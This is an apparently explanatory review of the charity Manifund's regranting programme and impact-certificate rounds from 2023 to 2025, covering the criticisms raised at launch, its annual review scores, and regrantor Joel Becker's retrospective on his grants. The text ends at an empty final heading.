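# Manifund's reviews of its own grantmaking and its regrantors' retrospectives, 2023 to 2025

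## How Manifund's funding worked, and the objections at its launch in 2023

Manifund is a small American charity that runs a website for funding other people's charitable projects. Most of the money goes to AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it is distributed through regranting, in which a donor gives grant budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone where the money goes. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), these budgets had totalled $5.2 million since 2023. The charity has also run rounds in which investors buy shares in charitable projects and earn money if the projects turn out well. Its co-founder Austin Chen, his colleagues and some of the regrantors have since published their opinions of what worked in these programmes.

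Chen had co-founded Manifold Markets, a company whose site lets people bet play money on future events. In 2022 the company set up a charity so that users could turn their winnings into donations. In early 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked for a site to run an experimental funding round, and Chen brought in Rachel Weinberg, a programmer, to build it. That site became Manifund. Manifund's *YC W24 Application*, a pitch to the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists Chen and Weinberg as founders, with Weinberg writing more of the code and Chen raising the money.

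Regranting joined the site a few months later, when money was hard to get quickly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and so had the Future Fund, its philanthropic arm for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The Future Fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022. The collapse left some recipients with nothing and others afraid they would have to pay the money back, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. In its review of 2023, Manifund recalled that grant decisions had become especially slow across effective altruism, the movement that tries to find where charity does the most good. Chen and Weinberg had waited on such decisions themselves.

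### One regrant, from donor to grantee

In July 2023 Matthew Farrugia-Roberts received $10,500 to write introductory material on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. A donor had given the money to Manifund's registered charity for regrantors to spend. One of those regrantors, Adam Gleave, runs the AI safety organisation FAR AI. He had mentored Farrugia-Roberts, was still working with him, and thought the project worth funding.

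Gleave then had to explain the choice in public. In a write-up that Manifund reprinted in its newsletter, he argued that alignment researchers had suddenly become interested in the theory and that a good introduction would save many of them time. Farrugia-Roberts had studied the subject for a master's thesis and had taught a lot. Manifund's staff then checked that the grant was legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission. Once they approved it, the money moved into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient could withdraw it. Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation.

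In its guide to regranting, Manifund reserved the right to veto any grant for any reason but promised to defer strongly to the regrantor, so the staff check was not a second review of a grant's merit. Legal questions could still delay funding. Holly Elmore wanted money to organise people in favour of a moratorium on frontier AI, so Manifund had to find out how much political advocacy a charity may fund. Lantern Bioworks, which hoped to prevent tooth decay with a modified bacterium, was a company, so Manifund had to work out how to buy a stake in it. Both proposals came through the open call, a public listing where anyone may post a proposal and anyone may fund it.

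Gleave's grant is a fair example of what regranting is for, because a former mentor knows things about a researcher that no committee could learn from an application form. But a former mentor may also have other reasons for wanting that researcher to do well. Since nobody else judged the merits, Manifund relied mostly on publication to guard against favoritism.

### What Manifund took from the Future Fund, and what it changed

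The Future Fund (2022) had announced its own regranting programme in February 2022, with a first cohort of 21 people and budgets typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars. It paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants, and unspent budgets expired after six months. Its staff screened recommendations for conflicts of interest and possible harm. The Future Fund said it had no plans to publish the list of regrantors.

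Manifund started with about $2 million, while it estimated that the Future Fund's programme had distributed roughly $100 million in six months. Its regrantors were volunteers. Chen suspected that the Future Fund's pay had created bad incentives and looked bad, and he could not decide whether paying by the grant, by the hour or by commission would be better, so he launched without pay. Manifund also published almost everything about its grants, including who gave, who received, how much and why. It wanted outsiders to comment on the grants, and it wanted regrantors to build a record that donors could inspect before trusting them with more money. Manifund's later reviews matter because that record is useful to donors only if someone checks how the grants turned out.

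Most of the first year's money came from one anonymous donor, whom Manifund calls "D". D had liked the Future Fund's programme and offered about $1.5 million in 2023 for five regrantors whom D nominated, with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund thought five were too few for good discussion or a wide spread of grants, so it picked others itself and gave them about $50,000 each. D did not fund these smaller budgets, which came mainly from a general support grant to Manifund from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another funder of AI safety work. Manifund launched with 14 regrantors in total, and 11 people held the smaller budgets over the year.

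In both tiers, the regrantors' budgets added up to more than the money behind them, which was $1.4 million for the large budgets and $400,000 for the small ones. In the small tier, at least, Manifund was counting on some regrantors not to use their budgets. The tiers also differed in who was chosen. D picked well-credentialed experts, while Manifund was willing to choose people who had never made a grant, reasoning that senior grantmakers can usually find money for their ideas elsewhere. The Future Fund had reasoned similarly in 2022, when it leaned towards people without easy access to funds, so in this respect Manifund's picks followed the original model more closely than D's did.

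### Impact certificates

Alexander's experimental round, for which Weinberg built the site, used impact certificates instead. An impact certificate is a share in a charitable project, and its holder receives money if a funder later rewards the project's results. That funder is called a retroactive funder, and a round in which projects sell certificates to investors is called an impact market.

In an invented example, a researcher needs $8,000 to build a public database. She sells 80% of the project's certificate to investors for that sum and keeps the other 20%. A year later, the retroactive funder judges the finished database to be worth $15,000 and buys the whole certificate for that amount. The investors receive $12,000, a profit of $4,000, and the researcher receives $3,000 on top of the original $8,000. If the database had been useless, the funder would have paid nothing and the investors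 would have lost their $8,000. If those are the only two outcomes, the investors break even on average when the chance of success is two in three (8,000 ÷ 12,000), so they should invest only if they think the odds are better than that.

Manifund explains that founders can keep part of their certificate to sell later or to share with people who help. In Manifold's round at the end of 2023, a project received investment only if investors' offers reached the minimum its founder had set. Founders who missed the minimum but did the work anyway could still win a prize.

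Impact certificates are meant to make funding decisions easier. Alexander pointed out in *Impact Markets* that a charitable funder normally has to predict which projects will work, whereas a retroactive funder only has to see which ones did. Investors still have to predict, but they risk their own money. Certificates therefore rely on a funder's judgement after the work ends, rather than on an expert's judgement before it starts, as regranting does. Alexander's first round, with about 20 small forecasting projects, had not yet been judged when the regranting programme opened.

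### The objections in the launch thread

Manifund announced the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum in early July 2023. Most comments were friendly. The critical ones were mainly about who held the budgets and how public grantmaking would affect applicants.

Chen and Weinberg, who are married to each other, had each taken one of the $50,000 budgets. An anonymous commenter asked whether Manifund was just picking people its founders knew and liked. Another commenter, Elizabeth, asked more neutrally how Manifund had chosen its regrantors and whether there was a conflict of interest. Chen answered that the two budgets were meant to make the people building the site use it for real, a practice programmers call dogfooding. Weinberg agreed that the arrangement looked bad and said she had at first refused the budget. But making grants had already led her to change the questions regrantors answer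 on the site, how it displays projects short of money, and how applicants set their funding targets.

Commenters under Manifund's post questioned whether that required $50,000 each. One suggested $50, or fake money. Another thought $5,000 or $10,000 might be enough. Chen replied that $10,000 covers a month or two of somebody's salary, which amounts to a single grant. A third commenter found it odd that people who had built a play-money market doubted that play money produces realistic behaviour. A commenter who had applied for grants before gave the best answer, which was that applicants do not treat a pretend funder the way they treat a real one. This seems right, and it justifies using real money, but it does little to justify using $100,000 when the whole pool for small budgets was about $400,000.

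Weinberg also argued that her budget would otherwise have sat in a bank account. Within a week this was a weak defence, because 15 people had applied to become regrantors and Manifund was looking for money to give budgets to those on its waiting list.

The founders' replies did not fully resolve the governance concerns. Elizabeth was not fully satisfied by Chen's answer but thought the anonymous donor was the one entitled to object, and the founders said they had told their main donor in advance. But the small budgets came mostly from SFF's general support, so the donor's consent settled little. Chen and Weinberg, then Manifund's only staff, screened every regrant. The charity's board was Chen and two others, who had joined when it only passed on Manifold users' donations, and Manifund later listed a stronger board among its needs. The grants were public, though, and Chen invited critics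 to look them up and judge for themselves, an offer the Future Fund's unnamed regrantors could hardly have made.

A commenter named Gideon objected that the cohort of regrantors wasn't diverse enough. He argued that if regranting is good at exploring, it loses much of that advantage when the regrantors move in the same circles. He saw nobody from Africa or Latin America and few people from Asia. He also wanted more women, more people from the humanities and social sciences, and perhaps a regrantor sceptical of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had basically no effect on what he funded; he thought knowing about different opportunities mattered more. Weinberg, however, thought geographic spread was important because people without connections in the San Francisco Bay Area found it much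 harder to get funded. She was disappointed that the cohort had so few members even from Britain, which she attributed to Manifund working from San Francisco and knowing people there.

Gideon seems to have had the stronger argument. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*, a request for $5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work), lists the organisations its regrantors came from, including Anthropic, OpenAI and several well-known AI safety and effective altruism groups. Manifund acted on the criticism, and within a week it had taken on Renan Araujo, who had contacts across South America, India and Southeast Asia. In *Manifund Regranting Program*, another funding request from that summer, Chen asked for money to back "offbeat" regrantors, some with no tie to effective altruism. The obstacle was a lack of money, as Manifund's pitches for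 regranting to Open Philanthropy and another funder, Lightspeed Grants, both failed.

Another objection was that applications were public. One of the first grants helped with a researcher's medical expenses, and Ozzie, a commenter with experience of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), thought that only donors should see such details. Chen disagreed, writing that ideally almost nothing would be private except dangerous information, such as how to build a bomb, though he put the chance of Manifund changing course within a year at perhaps 30%. He added that applicants had plenty of other funders, and Manifund did send sensitive cases to LTFF, SFF and Open Philanthropy. But Manifund's selling point was that it moved faster than established funders, so applicants who needed privacy had to give up that speed. Another commenter noted that public applications expose people with rare names more, because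 their applications are much easier to find with a search engine than those of someone called John Smith.

Elmore soon faced public scrutiny as an applicant. When Manifund's newsletter called her record "stellar", a reader named Zach said this was hagiography and that her published research looked typical. Chen thought his objection was a strange nitpick. Elmore took no offence, largely agreed with Zach about the research, and thought it was important that people could question such praise when money was at stake. Not every applicant would take such criticism so well, but if the process had been private, probably no one would have challenged the claim.

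The FTX Future Fund had given Manifund's charity $500,000 for the programme that turns Manifold winnings into donations, and someone asked whether FTX money was also funding the regrants. Manifund answered that it intended to fund them from its other donations. It had spent about $120,000 of the Future Fund's money and would not rule out using the rest for something else, though it admitted that the ethics were thorny.

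Ozzie's last warning was that regrantors might not spend their budgets. Chen called this one of his top concerns. The regrantors had held their budgets for a few weeks by then, and grants were coming more slowly than he had expected. A week after the launch they had committed about $70,000, less than a twentieth of the total. Chen guessed that they were busy, that write-ups took time, and that some were playing "funder chicken", each waiting for somebody else to pay. A public listing may encourage this, since every regrantor can see whether another has funded a project. Manifund organised an evening of writing up grants together, but by the time it applied to Open Philanthropy it had committed only about $0.8 million of the $2.4 million it had raised since its founding. Much of the money in the large budgets went out in the last weeks of the year.

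## The 2023 annual review and Joel Becker's account of being a regrantor

In its review of 2023, Manifund reported sending $2.06 million to 88 projects. Ordinary grants to 54 of them made up almost all of the money, and the other 34 raised $45,000 through impact certificates. Technical AI safety received $1.57 million across 27 projects, about three-quarters of the total. AI governance received $112,000 across ten projects, and biosecurity received $97,000 across four. These figures overlap because a project could count under several headings. Forecasting had the most projects, 35, but received only $76,000 because most of them were tiny entries in certificate rounds.

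A single grant made up a quarter of the technical total. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the regrantors with a large budget, gave $400,000 for language model research supervised by the AI safety researcher Ethan Perez. Aschenbrenner gave the first $200,000 a couple of days after Perez told him that the projects badly needed money for computing. He gave the other $200,000 two months later, after seeing the progress.

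### Marks out of ten

Chen and Weinberg, who wrote the review, scored each of Manifund's programmes out of ten but gave no scoring criteria. The small regrantors got 8, the large regrantors and impact certificates each got 7, and the open call got 6. Most of the grants were only months old, so the scores could hardly reflect results. The reasons given suggest that the regranting scores mostly reflected how active the regrantors were.

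The large regrantors, whom the anonymous donor D had picked, were busy people, and Manifund thought even $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. They made fewer grants than the small regrantors and discussed them less. The exception was Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who made nine grants and got a bigger budget as a result. The average difference between the tiers was small. Five large regrantors initiated five grants and supported 15, while 11 small regrantors initiated 11 and supported 41. Regrantors in both tiers therefore initiated an average of one grant each, while those in the large tier supported three each and those in the small tier nearly four. But Hubinger's nine grants raise the large tier's average considerably, and the large regrantors had far more money to give.

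Until the last couple of weeks of the year, much of that money looked likely to go unspent. Then Hubinger, Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recommended enough grants to use it up. Manifund was glad the money went out but doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in December. The regrantors could probably have found slightly better projects earlier, or funded the same ones sooner. They also recommended more than the pool could cover, so Manifund refused two grants that it would have approved at another time, and apologised to the applicants. Manifund said it had not anticipated the rush, although the pool was never large enough to cover all the large budgets in full.

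Each regrantor had reason to wait, since money spent in August would not be available for a better project in November. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with a small budget, wrote on Manifund that he had been waiting until the end of the year in case something more promising came up. He kept some money back for one organisation that he then doubted he would have time to evaluate. Marcus Abramovitch, who ran a cryptocurrency trading fund and also had a small budget, put his remaining $16,650 into one project. He explained on Manifund that he hadn't known how to spread his budget over the months, or whether he would get any more. Regrantors who wait like this have to rush when their budgets are about to expire, and Chen later acknowledged that in other years, too, many regrants went out in the programme's last months.

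The small regrantors got the highest mark because several went looking for things to fund. Becker and Renan Araujo invited nine people with ties to China to apply for scholarships of $2,400 to $4,800 for research on AI safety or governance. Gavriel Kleinwaks, who worked on pandemic prevention, gave $41,700 for a proposal to the British government on detecting pathogens and using ultraviolet light to disinfect air. The applicants needed the money fast because they had an October deadline. Becker had found the project but passed it to her because he had a conflict of interest. Other small regrantors did little or withdrew, as Manifund had expected.

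### Small donors and the open call

The open call brought in 150 proposals in 2023, and about 40 individuals gave a total of $95,000. Manifund had no earlier relationship with many of these donors and was surprised by how many there were. The largest independent donation was $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who was doing independent research on the inner workings of AI models. Abramovitch also gave Bloom $25,000 from his regranting budget.

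The open call got the lowest of the three marks because it created constant work for a staff of one and a half. Many proposals looked weak or unsuitable, and regrantors mostly preferred projects they had initiated themselves, though Chen spent half of his budget on the open call. The largest sum among the review's open-call examples was $190,000 for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Tristan Hume of Anthropic, a regrantor, gave $150,000 of it.

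Manifund had hoped that publishing good regrants would persuade other people to add money to regrantors' budgets. Almost nobody did, and Becker saw only one person, Cullen O'Keefe, give to regrantors at all. Individual donors preferred to choose projects themselves, and in the first year publishing the grants seems to have drawn them mostly to projects.

### Judging people who know more than you do

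Chen and Weinberg admitted in the review that they could hardly judge the regrantors' choices, because Manifund, looking back, lacks the expert knowledge that went into each grant. They still thought the projects were generally of high quality. They wrote that almost every grant met at least one of three conditions: someone with special knowledge of the team or the work had evaluated it, it had made something happen that would otherwise have happened later or not at all, or it was an obviously good grant of the kind LTFF would make.

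Only the second of these is about the difference the money made. The first is a reason to trust the grantmaker. The third almost counts against a grant, because if LTFF would have funded the project anyway, regranting added little beyond speed. D reviewed the programme in September and found the regrants somewhat better than expected, but that was before the rush at the end of the year.

In *Quick thoughts on Manifund’s application to Open Philanthropy*, Sempere (2023) had suggested a tougher test, comparing the grants that Manifund, SFF, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds (which runs LTFF) had made that year. He disclosed that he held a Manifund budget himself. He thought Manifund's value was still undetermined, while its opportunity cost was fairly high, because Chen could have used his engineering skills elsewhere. The review did not compare Manifund's grants with those of the other funders.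 Manifund asked readers whether its assessment seemed accurate, but the only comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post was an automatically generated summary.

Manifund also learned little from the grantees. Chen and Weinberg reported that, as far as they could tell, grantees and grantmakers had little contact after a grant was made, and that Manifund offered no further support. They were considering asking regrantors to check in monthly.

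### Becker's eight grants

Becker, an economist by training, published his own account of the programme. He wrote that he had been a regrantor in the second half of 2022, but he meant 2023. His dated grants on Manifund total $51,000, which is his $50,000 budget plus a $1,000 donation.

Becker gave the largest amount, $17,550, to ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's publication about China and technology, which has since grown to five full-time staff. Greg Sadler received $10,000 for the expenses of Good Ancestors Policy, and Sempere received $8,000 for ALERT, a planned emergency team for global catastrophes. The philosopher Robert Long received $7,200 for research on AI consciousness. Becker's other grants, of $2,500 or less each, went to Elmore's campaign for an AI moratorium, a forecasting news site, a study linking neuroscience with research on the inner workings of AI, and one of the China scholarships.

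Becker had expected his unusually large professional network to be his advantage. He had previously run a selective fellowship (Chen had been in it) and planned to choose people rather than projects. But only the grant to Sadler came from asking his network for recommendations, and only the one to Long came from private knowledge that he would have had anyway. He wasn't sure why. Perhaps good tips come up in conversation, and 2023 had been an isolated year for him. A $50,000 budget was also too small to act on the most exciting kind of tip, that a talented person should start an organisation. And people asked for recommendations don't easily think of new ideas. Sadler's name, for example, came from somebody who had already made a regrant to him.

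Becker still endorsed his strategy of improving funding for AI safety and biosecurity as a whole rather than making his own grants look good. He worked quickly, criticised proposals in public and looked for projects that other funders would miss because they were too small, too political or run by unknown people. Three of his grantees would not have asked anyone for money without him. If he thought better-informed funders could judge a project with less effort, he left it to them, and they did fund the ones he had been excited about. Sometimes he gave a small sum early as a signal to other funders, so that they would not all wait for someone else to go first.

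Sempere's experience suggests that such signals can work. He reported on Manifund that early funding from peers he respected had made him more excited about his project and had helped its supporters coordinate. ALERT became Sentinel, which has a team of forecasters watching for catastrophes and a separate emergency team. Sempere was much happier with the forecasters, because he had more confidence in their ability to foresee a crisis than in anyone's ability to respond to it.

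Becker's evidence for his own judgement is weaker. He was the first donor to nearly all of his projects, and most of them later raised significant money elsewhere, though ChinaTalk, his largest, had not done so when he wrote. Other regrantors endorsed his reasoning, and most of O'Keefe's donations to regrantors went to him. All of this shows that his peers thought well of him, but some of those peers were connected through the same grants. Sempere, for example, was both a fellow regrantor and a grantee. If Becker's early grants did work as signals, the later funding was partly a result of his choices, so it isn't independent confirmation that they were right.

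Becker thought that being answerable for his decisions had changed him more than the larger sums had. He felt responsible for whether a project happened, did not want to look foolish in front of colleagues, and was choosing projects that nobody else had approved yet. His ordinary donations now seemed careless to him. He planned to stop giving regularly and instead make larger, less frequent gifts with more thought, even if that meant leaving a pledge to donate part of his income. His account is some evidence for Manifund's view that publicity improves grantmaking, although it comes from one unusually reflective regrantor.

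Chen asked how long the work had taken and guessed 64 hours, allowing six hours for each of eight grants and one hour for each of 16 others Becker had investigated. Becker estimated 59 hours, with a range of 42 to 85, excluding extra time he had spent because he enjoyed the work and thought it good practice. By his estimate, he granted about $860 for each hour of unpaid work.

### The grant to Robert Long

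Becker considered the grant to Long by far his best. Long had a doctorate in philosophy and had led a research group on digital minds at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long asked for five weeks' salary to plan and carry out research on whether AI systems could be conscious or matter morally in their own right.

Becker disclosed in his write-up that he had briefly been Long's housemate in early 2023. That was how he learned that Long had experiments in mind that needed access to the most advanced AI models. Long had good contacts at the leading AI companies but had decided not to ask them for access. He was busy, he thought the request might annoy people, and a company had more or less declined a similar one a couple of months before. Becker found this absurd and thought Long should be considering whether to start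 a research group rather than whether to ask for a desk.

Long was spending a bit less than half his time on media requests, job applications and fundraising. Becker estimated this at 20 hours a week, or 100 hours over five weeks, and rounded it up to 120. He paid $60 an hour, for a total of $7,200, and other donors brought the funding to just over $12,000. Becker's doubts were that Long did not really need the money, that the grant could redirect only part of his work, and that Becker himself knew too little about the subject and was relying on Long's good sense.

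Long later reported on Manifund that the grant had been "absolutely clutch". He had done more of the experimental work Becker wanted and had finished a paper with Perez on whether AI systems' reports about themselves could be evidence of their moral status. This work led to further research, including a 2024 paper on whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection.

About a year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. According to Manifund, Eleos has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first welfare evaluations that a developer officially commissioned for a leading AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In November 2024, Long and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, with colleagues, argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that AI companies should start preparing for the realistic possibility of conscious or robustly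 agentic AI in the near future. Becker had been less keen on Long's work with Sebo, because the paper they were then writing involved no experiments.

So Becker picked the right person without an application round, and Long had not been looking for this kind of grant. It is harder to say how much the $7,200 contributed, because the paper with Perez was already under way, Long was an established expert, and his report credited the grant for the research but not for Eleos. Becker's advice to think about starting a group may have mattered more than the money, though Long might well have started one without that advice.

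### Could regrantors handle bigger budgets?

The Long grant also made Becker sceptical about scale. He expected each regrantor's returns to fall faster than a central fund's, because an individual finds fewer opportunities and uses up the best ones early. A regrantor's first grants would then look better than later ones.

Chen replied in the comments that this might become true eventually, but that most small regrantors could already grant $200,000 to $500,000 a year effectively. He said many had written beside their grants that they would have given more if they could, and that Manifund could always add regrantors because many people wanted to join.

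Becker was partly persuaded, at least about himself. He would happily have put another $150,000 into his existing grants, and he had passed up more than $200,000 of larger ones. With what he had already spent, that came to over $400,000 in five months, and he thought he could handle about $1 million part-time. But he thought his returns had dropped sharply after roughly the first $10,000. Once he had funded Long, anyone giving Becker money to regrant was relying on his taste rather than on things only he knew. He doubted that the other regrantors had $200,000 to $500,000 of productive grants to make.

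Chen and Becker were partly answering different questions, since a regrantor can find plenty of worthwhile projects without having an advantage in choosing them. In that case, a donor could just as well give the money to an established fund.

Small budgets also have drawbacks. Another commenter, who felt able to give away more than $500,000 a year, said that with more money regrantors could fund projects completely instead of adding $1,000 or $2,000 and hoping that others would follow. Abramovitch had a similar problem when he gave $15,000 to a project combining brain-computer interfaces with a method for steering AI models and expected other donors to supply the rest. They did not, and when he checked months later, the work had not started and the money was still in the researcher's account.

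Becker's most specific complaint was that over 30% of Manifund's money had gone to three recipients, MATS, Apollo Research and LTFF, which he didn't think especially benefited from regranting. Apollo tests AI systems for deception. Three regrantors coordinated its $310,000 grant, Manifund's largest at that point, according to Manifund's *What we’re funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023). Apollo's total later reached $335,000, and Apollo and MATS together received about a quarter of the year's money.

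A commenter replied that LTFF was a special case because Open Philanthropy was matching donations to it, which gave regrantors a reason to donate. The commenter thought the matching offer was misguided because it drew money away from other projects for no clear gain, and would have preferred Open Philanthropy to give LTFF a lump sum. Becker agreed. The matching explains why regrantors gave to LTFF, but Becker's point still holds, because a regrantor who gives to a fund leaves the decision to the kind of professional grantmakers that regranting is meant to supplement.

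He was largely right about Apollo too. Manifund now calls that grant less exciting than some others, because Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. MATS co-founder Ryan Kidd, also a small regrantor, told Manifund that a funder had contacted him after seeing MATS's public listing on the site. But that benefit came from the open call and did not depend on a regrantor's special knowledge.

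Later grants show that at least some regrantors can give away the amounts Chen had in mind. Becker gave away about $350,000 between July 2025 and April 2026. Nearly two-thirds of it went to two groups, Lyptus Research in Sydney and AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI. He said he had relied very heavily on his colleagues' opinions for the Lyptus grant, so he was still using personal contacts, but no longer mainly his own knowledge.

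The programme's money also stayed concentrated. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $2.0 million of grants in the cycle that began in spring 2025, and the three largest recipients received about a third of it. One was Lyptus, an early-stage group with no other donors on the site, the sort of recipient regranting is supposed to find. Another was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. Some of the regrantors who funded it said it had trouble raising money from the usual funders. A high share for a few recipients is therefore not a bad sign in itself, but it becomes one when other funders are already paying, as with Apollo.

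### What other regrantors wrote

No other regrantor seems to have published a retrospective as full as Becker's. Abramovitch came closest, with short updates on individual grants. He rated his grant to Bloom "10/10" after a few months of good research and regular reports, and promised to find more money if Bloom needed it. He was just as open about the brain-computer project having stalled, though he still believed in the researcher. When he made that grant, he said he wasn't qualified to judge the project and was betting on the people.

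Kidd, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Gavin Leech of the consultancy Arb Research have each made many regrants and explained a number of them, but mostly at the time of giving, before anyone could know the results. Manifund's own assessment of its regrantors is too generous to make up for the lack of later reviews. In *Who we’d like as regrantors*, written for its 2026 fundraising, Manifund said it was happy with every past regrantor, with one possible exception. Abramovitch's updates would be more useful to a donor deciding which of them should get a bigger budget.

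## Impact certificates: from hope in 2023 to doubt in 2024

Investors in impact certificates have a financial reason to check how a project turned out, which regrantors lack. In its review of 2023, Manifund called certificates its most exciting project and thought they could transform charitable funding, although little had been invested in them so far. It gave them a score of 7 because the system worked as intended but did not yet meet a clear demand.

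Retroactive funders seemed the hardest participants to find, since most donors expect to pay for future work. Good investors were scarce too, because choosing projects takes the same skill as evaluating grants. Manifund had also hoped investors would seek out promising projects and help them, but saw little of this.

### The first two rounds

Alexander's forecasting mini-grants ran from January to October 2023. Manifund counted 20 projects and $30,000 in prizes, and rated the round 7 out of 10. It wrote that everything had worked, though the projects seemed slightly worse than those in Alexander's original grants round. Alexander, in *Impact market mini grants results*, counted 18 projects and $31,000, and rated the round 4 out of 10. He agreed that the system had worked, but he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices. He found this "pretty damning" because investors were trying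 to pick what the final funders would value.

Five judges valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation. At those prices, only one project made a profit for its investor. Max Morawski had sold his whole certificate for $300 to fund classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. He expected about ten students and got 60, and the judges valued the result at $7,500. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two other projects they liked, so three of the 18 projects made a profit for their investors.

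Investors had spent $33,220 on projects that the judges originally valued at $21,125. The higher offers raised the total to $31,125, but some of that went to founders who had kept shares. Two founders alone were due $4,324, so investors as a group got back less than $27,000.

The largest investment was $8,000 to subsidise markets on Polymarket, a real-money betting site, and the judges saw little need for the subsidy. One commenter pointed out that 93% of the money came from a relative of the project's founder, so the investment is weak evidence about outside investors. The Base Rate Times, a site that presents prediction markets in the style of a newspaper, is a better example of what went wrong. Its founder valued it at $20,000, and nobody invested. He built it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000, more than all but one of the projects on the market. Alexander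 noted that in a normal grants round the founder could have asked for just his costs.

Even when judging after the fact, the judges sometimes had to predict how a project would turn out. One project, an impact market for investigative journalism in India, was still unfinished. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander offered the founder and the main investor either $1,000 immediately or up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded.

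Manifund tied its second round to an Open Philanthropy contest that offered $225,000 for essays about AI. Manifund contacted the organiser too late for an official partnership and had to approach the essayists itself. Five of them created certificates but none won, so Manifund scored the round 2 out of 10. The writers had also finished their essays before anyone could invest, so the money could reduce their financial risk but not help produce the work.

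### The 2024 ACX Grants market

Alexander received 351 proposals for the 2024 round of ACX Grants, his blog's grants programme, and directly funded 33 with $1.35 million. The rest could try the impact market. About 140 were interested and qualified, according to Alexander, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when he announced the market. That number later passed 50. Manifund reported in its May 2024 retrospective that investors had funded 12 projects to their minimum. Together, the 12 raised about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000.

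Because Alexander chose first, most of the obviously good projects never reached the market. But he had not rejected all the others on their merits. He liked a platform to help migrants start small businesses but did not feel qualified to judge it, and investors did fund it. He passed over a plan to hand out copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction in Bangalore because a similar project elsewhere had made people angry. Investors with the right knowledge could therefore have found good projects among those left over. However, the projects were hard to compare because they had no common theme.

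Investors paid $50,000 at a valuation of $200,000, so they owned about a quarter of the projects. If prizes were spread in proportion to the valuations, they would have to total $200,000 for investors to break even, because founders would receive the other three-quarters. If half of the 12 projects won prizes, the average prize would have to be about $33,000. If only two won, the same success rate as the mini-grants (three in 18), the average would have to be $100,000.

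Five retroactive funders had agreed to take part: the next round of ACX Grants, SFF, LTFF, the Animal Welfare Fund and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. Together they gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, so they could afford such prizes. Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* had particularly sought funders outside effective altruism's usual areas, such as biology or social science. Alexander warned that without them, a project might have only one or two possible buyers.

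Alexander's terms added further risks. Certificates would compete with new grant applications for the same money, and he would not buy any that he valued at less than half their starting price. If a project started at $20,000 and he later judged it to be worth $9,000, he would pay nothing. Only wealthy "accredited" investors could take part in the mini-grants, and they could keep their winnings, whereas the 2024 round was open to anyone but winnings could only go to charity.

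### Investors with $500 each

Halfway through the 2024 round, investors had shown so little interest that Manifund started giving people money to invest. It approved 24 of 26 applicants as "micro-regrantors" and gave each $500 to put into certificates. One donor, Anton Makiievskyi, paid for this and gave another $5,000 to a participant whose comments had impressed him. The $17,000 total equaled about a third of what the market raised.

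Manifund called the programme a huge success. It had assembled the group in about a week, and the participants discussed proposals with the founders and gave detailed feedback on the site. The 17 who answered a survey rated their enjoyment 3.8 out of 5 on average. But $500 was too little for most projects, so participants had to coordinate, and most didn't make good use of the chat channel Manifund provided for this. Some found the valuations and the auction extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being encouraged to seek a profit.

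These complaints were about the market, but most of what Manifund praised came from giving small budgets to interested people and asking them to explain their choices. That is regranting on a tiny scale, and it would probably have worked as well with ordinary donations. The survey also measured whether people enjoyed themselves, which is not evidence that they chose well.

### The Manifold Community Fund and the ChinaTalk contest

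The Manifold Community Fund rewarded projects for Manifold's users between November 2023 and February 2024. Manifund had planned to pay about $10,000 a month for three months, but it paid a total of $16,000 to 12 projects. It used the round to test several changes to the market.

One was to make offers every month instead of awarding all the prizes at the end. The judges' comments seemed useful to founders, but nobody accepted an offer before the final month. The judges priced only the work done so far, while the owners expected their projects to become more valuable. If a half-finished tool is worth $500 now and its owners expect it to be worth $1,500 in two months, they have no reason to sell it for $500. Judging also took a long time and wasn't much fun. Fewer of Manifold's staff took part each month, and the final evaluations were a month late.

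Certificates were rarely traded in earlier rounds, because anyone who wanted to trade had to find a partner. Manifund added an automated market maker, a program that holds cash and shares and always quotes a price at which it will trade. People traded more, but every certificate was overpriced. Manifund suspected that this was because nobody could sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Someone who thought a project was overpriced but owned none of it had no way to lower the price. The program also needed cash and shares to start, which inflated the opening valuations.

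Manifund also replaced the opening auction with a fixed price, hoping to simplify the sale, but this caused more confusion than the auction had. In an auction, a founder can set a low minimum and still receive more if investors are keen. With a fixed price, the minimum is also the target, so founders who asked for more were more likely to get nothing.

Like the Base Rate Times, the best projects in the round went ahead without raising money from investors first. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

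The ChinaTalk essay contest offered $6,000 for bold predictions about China, and this time Manifund had an official partner. In its 2023 review, Manifund expected 50 to 100 submissions, but its site lists nine projects for the contest. No investors took an interest, the certificates confused the essayists, and few entries made the concrete predictions that Manifund wanted. Manifund admitted that the contest had been about its third priority. Still, people who can write an essay without outside money have little use for an investor, and the result suggests that a late partnership was not the main problem with the Open Philanthropy contest.

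### Would retroactive funders overpay?

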